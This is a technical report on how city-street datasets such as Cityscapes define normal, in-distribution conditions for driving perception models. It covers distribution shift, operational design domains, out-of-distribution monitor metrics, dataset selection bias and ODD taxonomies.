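# Defining normal operating conditions for driving perception from city street datasets

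## Driving perception, training data and the meaning of in-distribution

A driving perception model turns an automated vehicle's sensor measurements into a description of the surrounding street. It is usually a neural network trained on recorded scenes that people have labelled, so its developers know its accuracy only for scenes like those. Input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same range of scenes, in similar proportions, as the training data; all other input is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Researchers often use a benchmark dataset such as Cityscapes, a collection of labelled images from mostly German city streets, to represent normal driving conditions. They have different ways of deciding whether a new image belongs with the dataset, so the conditions that count as normal also differ.

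### What the model does and how developers score it

Semantic segmentation, the running example here, assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or car. The model takes a camera image as a grid of colour values and computes one number per class for each pixel. A final step called the softmax rescales these numbers to be positive and add up to one, and the class with the largest number becomes the pixel's label. The Cityscapes benchmark scores models on 19 classes.

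Training gradually adjusts the network's internal parameters until its labels closely match the human ones. A large network can match the labels on its training images and still do badly on others, so developers hold some images back. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, divided their 5,000 finely labelled images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (comparing versions of a model during development) and 1,525 for the final test, whose labels they did not release. No city appears in more than one part, which keeps neighbouring video frames in the same part. These frames are almost identical, so a model trained on one and tested on another can score well by remembering the first. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, call this leakage and count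 the reuse of one city district in training and test data as a possible form of it.

The standard score is intersection over union. For a given class,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

where TP (true positives) is the number of pixels that the model rightly gives to the class, FP (false positives) the number it wrongly gives to the class, and FN (false negatives) the number of the class's pixels that it misses. Suppose 110 pixels of an image show a person. The model marks 90 pixels as person, and 80 of those are right. Then TP = 80, FP = 10 and FN = 30, and the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If the image has 10,000 pixels in all and the model makes no other mistake, it has labelled 99.6% of them correctly, which sounds a good deal better and hides the fact that more than a quarter of the person is missing. Cordts and colleagues add up the counts over the whole test set, leave out pixels that annotators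 marked as unclear, and average the result over the classes. That average is the mean IoU, or mIoU.

Cordts and colleagues got an mIoU of about 0.10 with a fixed guess that ignores the image and assigns each pixel position its most frequent label in the training data. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) used three pretrained networks that reach 0.801, 0.809 and 0.825 on the Cityscapes validation images. Objects that fill much of the image dominate mIoU, so Cordts and colleagues added a variant that gives small instances more weight. mIoU also ignores the consequences of errors. Abrecht and colleagues point out that labelling a person as road is more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck.

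### The same-distribution assumption

An mIoU of 0.825 summarises performance on 500 images. To expect the same score on the road, developers have to assume that the training images, the test images and the images the vehicle will meet in operation are all independent draws from one distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. Cityscapes roughly satisfies it for training and test data, because Cordts and colleagues balanced the dataset's three parts by region, city size and time of year. This balancing can't ensure that the images met in operation come from the same distribution, because those images depend on where and when somebody drives.

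Suppose a model mislabels 5% of pixels by day and 40% at night. A test set recorded entirely by day gives an error rate of 5%, but if the vehicle spends half its time in the dark, its error rate on the road is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40%, or 22.5%. The test contains no night scenes, so its result would still be 5% if the night error were 10% or 90%. A high test score is therefore compatible with almost any performance outside the tested range. Abrecht and colleagues add that this misjudgement of performance stays hidden unless someone checks how the network behaves in the target conditions.

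The model's confidence is a poor safeguard. Softmax values sum to one over the known classes, with no output for "none of these", so the model has to score a mattress in the lane as a mixture of road, car, person and the other classes. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) observe in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that segmentation models often give such input a wrong label with high confidence.

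More careful sampling cannot simply make the assumption true either. Developers see only a finite sample of the world's streets, and Abrecht and colleagues consider even an approximately independent and representative sample very hard to obtain for such data, because so much of the risk comes from events that are individually rare. They also mention that streets change, as when electric scooters appeared after many detection datasets were complete.

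### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often an input x and its correct label y occur together. It factorises as p(y|x)p(x) or as p(x|y)p(y), and the usual names for changes in the distribution depend on which factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. They also list a camera that begins to blur, fog heavier than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. A car in the dark is still a car, but the model can get it wrong because it has only an approximation of p(y|x), fitted where training images were plentiful and more or less arbitrary elsewhere.

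In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the way each class looks, stays the same. This can happen when a vehicle moves from a town with few cyclists to one with many. Suppose that 20% of cyclists and 10% of pedestrians appear in the distance as the same blurred upright shape. If cyclists are a tenth of the people on the street, the shape is a cyclist with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.09), or 18%. If they are half, the probability is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or 67%. The best guess changes from pedestrian to cyclist, even though both look the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating class proportions, calls the difference between label shift and covariate shift subtle, which is fair because the change in p(y) alters p(y|x) in this example and in general alters p(x) as well.

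In concept shift, the distribution of street images, p(x), stays the same, but the correct labels for those images, p(y|x), change. For example, if a revised labelling guide moves pickups from "car" to "truck", a model trained under the old guide will now misclassify pickups.

Semantic shift occurs when kinds of object appear that the training labels do not include, so p(y) was zero for some class in training and is above zero on the road. For example, Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector trained without electric scooters to classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. Shoeb and colleagues separate such new kinds of object from anomalies, by which they mean unusual members of a known class, such as a vehicle of an odd type. Semantic and covariate shift can occur separately or together, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent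 axes. On this view, a scooter in familiar daylight is a large semantic shift, a familiar car in fog is a large covariate shift, and a scooter in fog is both.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic shift" and "label shift" for the same thing, while Hodge and colleagues use semantic shift as the general name for label and concept shift, and illustrate label shift with a new class. There is some logic in treating a new class as label shift, since a class that goes from zero to a few per cent is formally a change in p(y). But for a perception model, a new class is quite different from a change in the proportions of known classes, because the right label is not among the model's available outputs.

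### The operational design domain

Safety engineers, by contrast, first state where and when a system is supposed to drive, and then look for evidence that it can. The stated conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), whose vocabulary the automotive industry generally uses, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics, but the definition allows for others. One of the document's examples is a vehicle that operates only within a particular military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

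The same document defines "routine/normal" operation more broadly than the everyday phrase suggests. Operation is normal whenever the system drives within its ODD and has no failure that prevents it from doing its job reliably, and this includes responses to urgent, safety-critical events. A child running into the road on a clear afternoon is therefore part of normal operation for a city system, and its perception model has to handle the scene. Brief disturbances need not end normal operation either. SAE International describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires visible lane lines. When the lines are faded over a short stretch, the feature follows the vehicle ahead or a digital map, and it prompts the human to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer.

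The concept has since moved into regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs describes the accompanying guidance document, whose subjects include the ODD.

The ODD should account for weaknesses in the perception model. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the example of cameras that work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at a shallow angle, in which case the ODD should include detail on lighting. If the developers cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions they have defined, they may have to restrict those conditions further. Hawkins also recommends using the written ODD to check which conditions a dataset covers.

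### Inside the domain and still unfamiliar

A situation can be within the ODD without being in-distribution, as Hodge and colleagues show with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, contains everything the system could experience. C, the ODD, lies inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the model has learned to represent, lies inside C. M contains scattered gaps, B, where the model fails because of its structure or how its training went. For a system with no restrictions, Level 5 on SAE's scale, C coincides with W.

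Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car on the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C because nobody designed the system for China. A rare European sign lies inside C because the designers promised to handle it, but it may well lie outside M because it appears in only a handful of training images, too few for the model to learn it. Another European sign falls in B because the model failed to learn it when the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Hodge and colleagues class both European signs as OOD with respect to the model, although both are inside the ODD. A check of the stated conditions would pass both, because the car is in Europe, the weather is fine, and the sign is one found on European roads.

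Training data can also fall outside the ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which used a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined an ODD, chiefly as a set of permitted positions and angles of approach, and compared an existing public dataset with it. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside. They discarded the rest before training, but a team that uses a dataset unfiltered can't assume that all of it lies within the ODD. The same mismatch could arise in driving, because it occurred when the people who collected the images and the people who defined the ODD had different purposes.

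### Described conditions and pixels

Part of the difficulty is that an ODD is written in words, while a camera model receives numbers. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish two distributions. The ODD distribution covers described properties of the world, such as rain, night, a junction or a wheelchair user, and how often they occur. The sensor data distribution covers the pixel patterns that a particular sensor produces given those properties. Two different cameras on the same car share the ODD distribution but differ in their sensor data. If the camera is replaced, its sensor ages, or a software update alters the image processing, the pixels change even though the ODD description remains true.

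The two also differ enormously in size. A description with five kinds of weather, three of light and ten of road layout has 150 combinations, and a recording team can plan to cover them all. A single Cityscapes image has 2,048 by 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, more than six million numbers. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that specification at the pixel level is impossible, that the ODD can only be a coarse description, and that nobody can list every property that matters. The description can guide what to record, but the details it leaves out have to be captured incidentally, so they want recordings from varied real situations rather than a test track or a simulator. A dataset may have thousands of images tagged "rain" and still contain no headlights reflected in standing water, and the tag would not reveal that gap.

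### Three tests of in-distribution

When a paper or a safety argument calls an image in-distribution, it may be relying on any of three tests.

The image may *match the listed conditions*, which someone checks by comparing its weather, place, time and other conditions with the stated domain. This requires information about the scene, often from other sensors. Dario and colleagues could check the aircraft's position and attitude but not the weather, because their dataset had no record of it.

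An image may count as in-distribution because it *resembles the training data*. Checking this requires the training images and a measure of similarity. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cityscapes training set as its reference and gives each new image an in-distribution score, which is higher when the image is more like the reference.

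In-distribution can also mean that the model *meets an accuracy requirement* on such images. Henriksson and colleagues, for instance, count a whole dataset as in-distribution if the model can stay within a set level of error on it without rejecting too many pixels. Measuring that error requires correct labels, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have.

Dario and colleagues distinguish the ODD, the in-distribution domain and the model scope, which is the set of inputs on which a particular model is correct. They stress that a model may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues classify the gaps marked B as OOD because the model has not learned them, whereas Dario and colleagues would call a failure there an in-distribution error if the image resembles the training data. The second usage seems preferable, because if every failure counts as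 out-of-distribution, the claim that a model works in-distribution is true by definition.

### AUROC and FPR95

The resemblance test produces a score. A monitor, the component that decides at run time whether to rely on the perception model's input or output, compares the score with a threshold and accepts or rejects that input or output. Papers on such monitors mostly use two figures to judge how good the score is.

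AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, uses a single threshold. It is the error rate on the negative group when the threshold correctly classifies 95% of the positive group, and papers differ on whether in-distribution or OOD images are the positive group.

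Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and report the share of OOD images that it also accepts. Shoeb and colleagues, who work with individual pixels, set it so that the monitor catches 95% of OOD pixels, and report the share of in-distribution pixels that it also flags. A "false positive" is therefore a missed warning in Keser and colleagues' paper and a false alarm in Shoeb and colleagues' paper. An invented example, in which a monitor gives each of 100 in-distribution and 100 OOD images one of three scores, shows how far the two figures can diverge.

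| Score | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 5 |
| Middle | 35 | 5 |
| Low | 5 | 90 |

To accept 95 in-distribution images, the monitor must accept every image with a high or middle score, including 10 of the 100 OOD images. FPR95 is therefore 10% under the convention of Keser and colleagues. To catch 95 OOD images, the monitor must flag every image with a low or middle score, and it also flags 40 in-distribution images, so FPR95 is 40% under the convention of Shoeb and colleagues. The AUROC is 0.93 in both cases. FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

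AUROC has its own weakness when one group is tiny, as in road images, where a lost crate may cover one pixel in a thousand. If 1,000 of a million pixels show the crate, a monitor that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the rest raises 950 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Fewer than one in eleven flagged pixels then belongs to the crate, although both rates look excellent. Shoeb and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct. This measure can also be misleading. On one benchmark of lost objects in Cityscapes-like streets, a method they list as LR has the second-best precision-recall area of the sixteen they compare, at 83.7%, but an FPR95 of 100%. It ranks most obstacle pixels very well, but to catch 95% of them it would have to flag the entire street.

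## How recording and selection fix a dataset's conditions

An AUROC or FPR95 for a driving monitor depends on which images its testers counted as in-distribution. If they used Cityscapes as the reference, that depends largely on choices its makers made before anyone trained a model on it: where to drive, in what weather, with which camera, and which frames to keep. In this report, an image is in-distribution if it matches the conditions those choices produced in the dataset. The makers stated some of these conditions, but others are visible only in the dataset's statistics.

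### Streets, seasons and hours

Cordts and colleagues collected several hundred thousand frames from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, most of them in Germany and the rest in neighbouring countries. They recorded over several months in spring, summer and autumn, so the dataset has no snow-covered kerbs or low January sun.

The Cityscapes team deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain and snow because they believed such weather needs specialised techniques and datasets. This was a sensible way to keep a new benchmark manageable, but it leaves the limits of the covered weather vague, since drizzle, wet asphalt and thin fog are neither clearly included nor clearly excluded. The project's *Dataset Overview* page lists "Good/medium weather conditions" without defining "medium".

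The Cityscapes paper gives the seasons of the recordings but not the time of day. The dataset's overview page lists "Daytime", and *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026), which compares some thirty driving datasets, also lists Cityscapes as day only. Night is therefore outside the recorded conditions, although the dataset's makers gave a reason only for leaving out bad weather.

The choice of vehicle further limits where a dataset can be recorded. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) point out in *Towards Safer Cities*, a paper on planning urban datasets, that trams run every day through pedestrian zones where other vehicles are often not allowed. A dataset recorded from a car will have few views from inside these zones, however many cities it covers.

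### One camera and a tone curve for each image

The camera was a stereo pair of two-megapixel sensors, 22 cm apart, behind the windscreen, and it took 17 frames a second. Cordts and colleagues recalibrated it on site before each recording session. This kept the geometry of the images nearly constant, which helps with measuring depth, but gives a model trained on them no examples from another lens or mounting height.

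The sensors recorded 16-bit images, with up to 65,536 brightness levels per colour value. All the baseline models in the paper used an 8-bit version with 256 levels. Cordts and colleagues made this version by compressing the brightness values with a logarithmic curve. They fitted the curve to each image separately because this made the images easier to label, though they concede that it also made them less realistic.

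A simple curve of this kind, invented here for illustration, is

v = 255 × ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + m),

where x is the sensor reading at a pixel, v is the resulting 8-bit value, and m is the brightest reading that the curve allows for. On a bright day a patch of road might read 2,000 and the brightest point in the image 60,000, which gives the road a value of 176. If clouds make everything ten times dimmer, the road reads 200 and the brightest point 6,000. A camera that keeps m at 60,000 would now give the road a value of 123. With a new m for each image the value is 155, so more than half of the change in brightness has disappeared.

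The Cityscapes curves may differ in detail, but any adjustment made image by image will tend to remove some of the variation in light that the team spent months collecting. A vehicle with a fixed curve could also drive through the same German city on the same kind of afternoon and still record noticeably different pixel values. This difference would not show in the dataset's written description of its seasons and weather.

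### How 5,000 frames were chosen

Fine labelling took more than an hour and a half per image on average, so 5,000 images took at least 7,500 hours. Labelling several hundred thousand frames that way was impractical, so Cordts and colleagues picked the 5,000 by hand from the recordings of 27 cities, aiming for high diversity of foreground objects, backgrounds and overall layout. Each chosen frame is the twentieth in a 30-frame snippet lasting 1.8 seconds.

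For the other 23 cities they used a mechanical rule, taking one frame every 20 seconds or every 20 metres, whichever came first. This produced 20,000 images for coarse labelling, which took less than seven minutes per image. The distance limit comes first at any speed above one metre per second, which is slower than walking, so even this rule reflects a decision to sample mainly by distance rather than time. A car that waits a minute at a red light contributes about three images, and the next kilometre contributes 50.

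A control experiment by Cordts and colleagues gives some evidence that hand selection produced the intended diversity. They shrank the true labels of each test image by a factor of 128, found the training image whose shrunken labels were most similar, and used that image's labels as the prediction. This method has a large unfair advantage because it uses the test image's own labels to find the match, yet it reached an mIoU of only 21%. It should have scored much higher if the dataset consisted of a few standard street scenes with small variations. The images therefore seem to vary a great deal in layout, though they all share the same seasons, daylight and camera.

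They are also crowded. Cordts and colleagues counted 7.0 people and 11.8 vehicles per image in the training and validation images, compared with 0.8 and 4.1 in KITTI, an earlier dataset from Karlsruhe. They describe their own images as "biased towards busy and cluttered scenes".

It is hard to say how much of the busy traffic in Cityscapes comes from the selection of images. KITTI shows quieter suburban traffic, and Cordts and colleagues attribute the wider range of vehicle distances in Cityscapes to its higher resolution and careful labelling. The mechanically sampled images are a poor control because their coarse labels leave out small and distant objects, so the counts would not be comparable. Either way, using the dataset to define normal conditions builds in an assumption of busy traffic, which would not appear in a list of weather and seasons. Driving down an empty residential street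 early on a Sunday morning is ordinary, but a typical Cityscapes image shows a busier scene.

### Image frequencies and road frequencies

Statisticians call the general problem selection bias: the chance that an item enters the sample depends on what the item is like. Let p(x) be the share of scenes of kind x on the road, and s(x) the chance that a curator keeps such a scene. The share of those scenes in the dataset is then

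q(x) = p(x)s(x) / Σ p(x′)s(x′),

where the sum runs over all kinds of scene. The dataset matches the road only if s is the same for every kind that occurs, and a curator who looks for variety makes sure that it isn't. The tenth picture of an empty road adds little, so s is low there, and a crossing full of cyclists is worth keeping.

If 90% of scenes on the road are quiet and 10% are busy, and the curator keeps busy scenes at nine times the rate of quiet ones, half of the dataset will be busy. A model that mislabels 4% of pixels in quiet scenes and 12% in busy ones will then have an error rate of 8% on a test set with this mix, but 4.8% on the road. The test overestimates the error rate on the road in this case, but would underestimate it if the curator had preferred scenes where the model makes fewer errors.

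If the team had recorded s, the probability of selecting each scene, it could correct for the selection by weighting each test image by 1/s, but hand selection leaves no such record. A later study of real traffic could in principle supply the proportions needed to correct for the preference for busy streets. Night and heavy snow scenes had an s of zero, so there are no images to weight and the only remedy is to record some.

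Choosing training images for diversity still makes sense. If scenes had been sampled as often as they occur on the road, much of those 7,500 hours would have gone to nearly identical pictures of parked cars, and the model would have learned less about everything else. Problems arise if someone reads the test score as the accuracy to expect per kilometre, or assumes that the most common scenes in the dataset are also the most common in the city.

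### Thirty classes and nineteen scores

Selection also applies to the labels. Cordts and colleagues defined 30 classes based on their frequency, relevance, labelling effort and compatibility with existing datasets. The benchmark uses only 19 of them because the researchers excluded classes that were too rare. The Cityscapes overview page marks the eleven labels that no evaluation includes. Eight are recognisable things: parking areas, rail tracks, caravans, trailers, guard rails, bridges, tunnels and groups of poles. The other three, called ground, dynamic and static, are catch-all labels.

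Pixels with any of these labels count as void, so the scoring ignores them. Labeling every caravan as a building therefore does not lower a model's mIoU.

"Too rare" here means too rare in these recordings. Guard rails are uncommon in inner cities, according to the definition of the guard rail class, and tunnels presumably are too, but a ring road may have plenty of both. Recording inner-city streets therefore limited which classes are scored, as well as the scenery. A team that adopts the 19 classes for a vehicle with a wider domain has the same limit, even if it records all its own images.

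### What a split by city tests

The Cityscapes split places each city entirely in the training, validation or test part. It gives all three parts equal shares of large, medium and small cities, of cities in the west, centre and east, of cities in the north, centre and south, and of recordings from the beginning, middle and end of the year. A good test score therefore means that a model can handle new streets in a city similar to those it was trained on, recorded with the same camera and in the same seasons.

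*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), which trains video models on footage from the company NATIX, uses a less demanding split. It divides about 307,000 one-minute videos by trip and keeps the proportions of countries the same in each part. Two trips along the same street can end up in different parts, so a model may be tested on footage of its training streets from another day. Researchers would call the scores from both this split and the Cityscapes split in-distribution, but the Cityscapes split requires the model to handle new streets.

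Cordts and colleagues checked whether their three parts were as representative as they intended. They trained a network on only the 500 validation images and evaluated it on the whole test set and on eight subsets, one for each extreme of the four characteristics, such as the largest cities or the most easterly ones. For city size and both geographic directions, the results varied by less than 1.5 percentage points, and often by much less. The exception was the time of year, as the network did 3.8 points better on images from the end of the year than on the whole test set.

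The researchers attributed this to soft light under the frequent clouds of autumn. To test it, they used the outside temperature recorded by the vehicle as a stand-in for cloud cover. The network did 4.5 points better on cold days than on the whole test set, and 0.9 points worse on warm days. Training specifically for either condition improved the result for that condition but not for the balanced test set.

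The explanation is plausible, but the temperature check supports it less than it may seem to. Cold days come mostly late in the year, so the second comparison probably reuses many of the images from the first. Thinner foliage or fewer people outdoors could also make late-year images easier to label, and both would vary with temperature, as cloud cover does. Recording cloud cover for each image would have allowed a better test. The network was also weak by later standards, since a model of this type trained on the same 500 images reaches an mIoU of 58.3%. Stronger models might be less sensitive to the light.

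The gap between cold and warm days is still notable at 5.4 points, given that the dataset has no night, no winter and no heavy rain. The best and worst of the three published networks that Henriksson and colleagues selected differ by 2.4 points, so a team that compared two networks on test images from different months could easily pick the wrong one. The small differences between regions are evidence only about the regions sampled, which lie close together.

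### What other datasets recorded

The teams behind other driving datasets made different choices. The table compares Cityscapes with five widely used collections and three of the largest from 2025 and 2026. BDD100K consists of clips that tens of thousands of American drivers uploaded (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Mapillary Vistas contains still images contributed by users. nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset come from cars with several cameras and laser scanners. Of the newer collections, one comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, another comes from NATIX, and the third, CROWD, consists of dashcam videos that Alam and colleagues selected from YouTube.

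Most entries follow Alam and colleagues' comparison. The description of KITTI and Vistas as mostly clear comes from *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), which presents a dataset of fog, night, rain and snow. "Not stated" means the information is in neither Alam and colleagues' comparison nor the other works named here.

| Dataset | Places | Seasons | Weather | Time of day | Amount | Cameras |
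|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | Spring to autumn | No heavy rain or snow | Day | 25,000 labelled images | One stereo pair behind the windscreen |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | Not stated | Mostly clear | Day | 6 hours | Stereo camera on the vehicle |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | Not stated | Includes rain, fog and snow | Day and night | 1,111 hours | Forward cameras of many drivers |
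| Mapillary Vistas | Six continents | Not stated | Mostly clear | Mostly day | 25,000 still images | Phones, action cameras, professional rigs |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | Not stated | Includes rain | Day and night | 5.6 hours | Six |
| Waymo Open (perception) | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Not stated | Varied | Day and night | 11.3 hours | Several |
| NVIDIA Physical AI (2025) | 25 countries, over 2,500 cities | Not stated | Varied | Day and night | About 1,700 hours | Seven |
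| NATIX (from 2026) | 28 countries in Europe and North America, and Japan | June to December 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | About 5,500 hours | Several |
| CROWD (2026) | 10,538 places in 238 countries and territories | Unknown | No weather labels | 86% of videos day only | 36,204 hours | Dashcams of many uploaders |

Datasets have grown from covering one city to covering more than ten thousand, but these counts can be misleading. The 25 countries in NVIDIA's dataset, as announced in 2025, are the United States and 24 European countries, so it includes no streets in Asia, Africa or South America. NATIX's footage comes from a single half-year, and only 100 of its 5,500 hours were public when *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* appeared.

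CROWD reaches every inhabited continent, but very unevenly. The 106 places with the most footage, 1% of the total, contribute 69% of the hours, and more than half of the places have just one segment of video. New York supplies 2,280 hours, over twice as much as all of Africa. Alam and colleagues publish weights that balance the contributions of countries and localities. These can correct the proportions, but they cannot add footage for a town recorded on a single afternoon. The seasons covered are unknown because the dataset's makers could verify only the date of upload and decided not to treat dates in titles or captions as recording dates.

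Alam and colleagues selected footage in the opposite direction from Cityscapes, because they wanted routine driving. The most widely circulated dashcam clips tend to show crashes and confrontations, so they looked for long unedited city drives of the kind people play in the background to relax. They rejected segments dominated by collisions, near misses, police stops, emergency scenes or parades, and excluded drives mainly on motorways or rural roads.

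This represents uneventful city driving better than hand-picked frames can. But "routine" here is narrower than SAE International's "normal", and filtering out near misses may well remove footage of a child running into the road.

Some places supply far more driving data than others. Kroth and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 of 191 datasets came from Europe, half of those from Germany, and 40 from the United States. Sakaridis and colleagues define normal conditions as daytime and clear weather, with good visibility, no precipitation and no snow on the ground, and they say such images dominate Cityscapes, Vistas and KITTI. This definition is useful for an experiment, but as a description of driving in Oslo in December it would leave out most of the day.

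### One name for different distributions

A correct description of a dataset may not apply to the part a model was trained on. BDD100K is the clearest case. Yu and colleagues advertise its range of weather and light, and say that it has about as many night videos as day videos. Sakaridis and colleagues report that around 40% of the images for object detection were taken at night. Of the 10,000 images for semantic segmentation, 345 (3%) were taken at night and 23 show fog.

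Yu and colleagues write that they sampled the clips for segmentation at random from the whole dataset. If 40% of the dataset's images were taken at night, a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 4,000 night images, give or take a hundred, and a count of 345 would be practically impossible.

The two sets' different origins may be part of the answer. *Prepare Datasets*, a guide in the BDD100K team's code repository, lists one package of 100,000 images for detection and a separate one of 10,000 for instance segmentation. Weights & Biases' *The Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD110K) Dataset* adds that the smaller set is not a subset of the larger one, for "legacy reasons", although the two overlap considerably. This still doesn't explain the missing night images, because a random overlap would have included many of them. The selection must have favoured daylight at some stage.

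Wrong tags are a less likely explanation, because they would have to be extremely common, and differ sharply between the two sets, to turn 40% into 3%. *Cross-Domain Car Detection Using Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2019) did find day images tagged as night and night images tagged as day, which made it necessary to inspect the images by eye.

The difference can greatly change a test score. The model from the earlier example mislabels 5% of pixels by day and 40% at night. Its error rate would be 19% on a test set with 40% night images, but about 6% on one with 3%, where it would look like a sound model with a few bad frames. A report could give either figure as the model's result on BDD100K. A team that relies on the dataset's reputation for diversity would have even less protection than the proportion suggests, since Sakaridis and colleagues found severe labelling errors in the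 images taken in adverse conditions.

In other datasets, too, only part of the data is usable. nuPlan, a dataset for route and motion planning, contains about 1,200 hours of driving in four cities, but according to *ReDrive* (2026), only 120 of those hours have data from all sensors, including the cameras. *ReDrive* then uses only the front camera for pretraining, as *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* does with the NATIX footage. For NVIDIA's dataset, *ReDrive* gives 306,152 clips and NVIDIA gives 310,895. At 20 seconds per clip, that is 1,701 and 1,727 hours, so the two counts probably describe different versions. This difference is harmless, but anyone making a safety argument should still name the version and subset they rely on.

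### Recording to a specification

Cityscapes began with drives and a general aim, and its conditions were what remained after the exclusions. More recent guidance from Kroth and colleagues reverses this order. They propose to start with the domain in which the vehicle will operate, list the elements of it that a dataset should contain, compare existing datasets with that list, and note what is missing. The recording team then checks new recordings against the list and records more drives until the coverage is adequate.

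Their analysis also indicates limits to such planning. A team can choose its vehicle and sensors freely, and it can find cobbled streets, narrow junctions or tram crossings on a public map. It can only partly plan for weather, because forecasts give only a general indication. No comparable database lists temporary changes such as roadworks, and nobody can arrange in advance which pedestrians and cyclists will appear. The team has to record these as they occur. It therefore has the most control over conditions that don't change or move, while traffic, already the least visible assumption in Cityscapes, remains the hardest to specify.

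*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the industrial version of this process. Requirements for large automotive datasets now cover the distance to record in each country, the weather, the light, the type of road and the minimum number of objects such as traffic signs. Planners then look for the collection policy that covers the most required combinations in the fewest kilometres. Because such a policy avoids repeating conditions that are already covered, the frequencies of conditions in the dataset will differ from those on the road.

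Selection continues after deployment. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a loop, known in the industry as a data flywheel, in which engineers identify wrong predictions in operation, have those cases relabelled, retrain the model with them and release it again. In the formula above, s(x) now rises with the model's error rate on x. The dataset accumulates scenes that an earlier version of the model got wrong, but only those where a person or an automated check flagged the error, so it can still lack scenes where the model was confidently wrong. The in-distribution range also changes with each release, so a description written for the first version of the dataset may no longer fit the data used to train the deployed model.

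## Describing the covered conditions in words and tags

Engineers need a shared vocabulary to compare a dataset with a vehicle's ODD. Two people could disagree about whether a particular image fits a rough description of Cityscapes such as "German cities, daytime, good or medium weather." Standards bodies have therefore written ODD taxonomies, which are hierarchical lists of conditions with defined terms and, where possible, units. An image counts as in-distribution here if its conditions match the listed ones.

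### From three branches to measurable values

The British Standards Institution's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (PAS 1883, 2020) is an early taxonomy with three branches. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, signs and buildings. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the automated vehicle, including its speed. Each branch divides into attributes and sub-attributes, down to a list of permitted values or a number. Under scenery, for example, the drivable area has a surface, which can be icy, flooded, snowy, wet, covered by standing water, contaminated with leaves or oil, or affected by a mirage.

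Many environmental attributes have units. Anyone who states a rainfall rate, in millimetres per hour, must also give the period and area over which it is averaged. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100, and a cloudburst above that. Day means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient" lighting in between. The suggested measure for fog is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength. In uniform fog, the share of the beam that survives a distance d is 0.05^(d/MOR), so 74% of the light gets through 100 m of fog when the MOR is 1,000 m, and 22% when it is 200 m.

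A developer who lists a broad attribute in the ODD must comply with everything under it, including conditions the ODD doesn't mention, so "rain" without a limit includes cloudbursts. The draft of the later international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), has the same rule, and adds that if a system can handle only light rain, its ODD must specify light rain. The draft also requires an objective measurement for every attribute.

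The finished ODD can be a checklist or a series of sentences. BSI notes that a table may fail to capture dependencies, such as allowing motorways only when it isn't raining. The two formats can also disagree, as they do in BSI's own example of a trial in a London park. The checklist permits snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but the sentences permit both without a limit and so, read strictly, allow deep snow.

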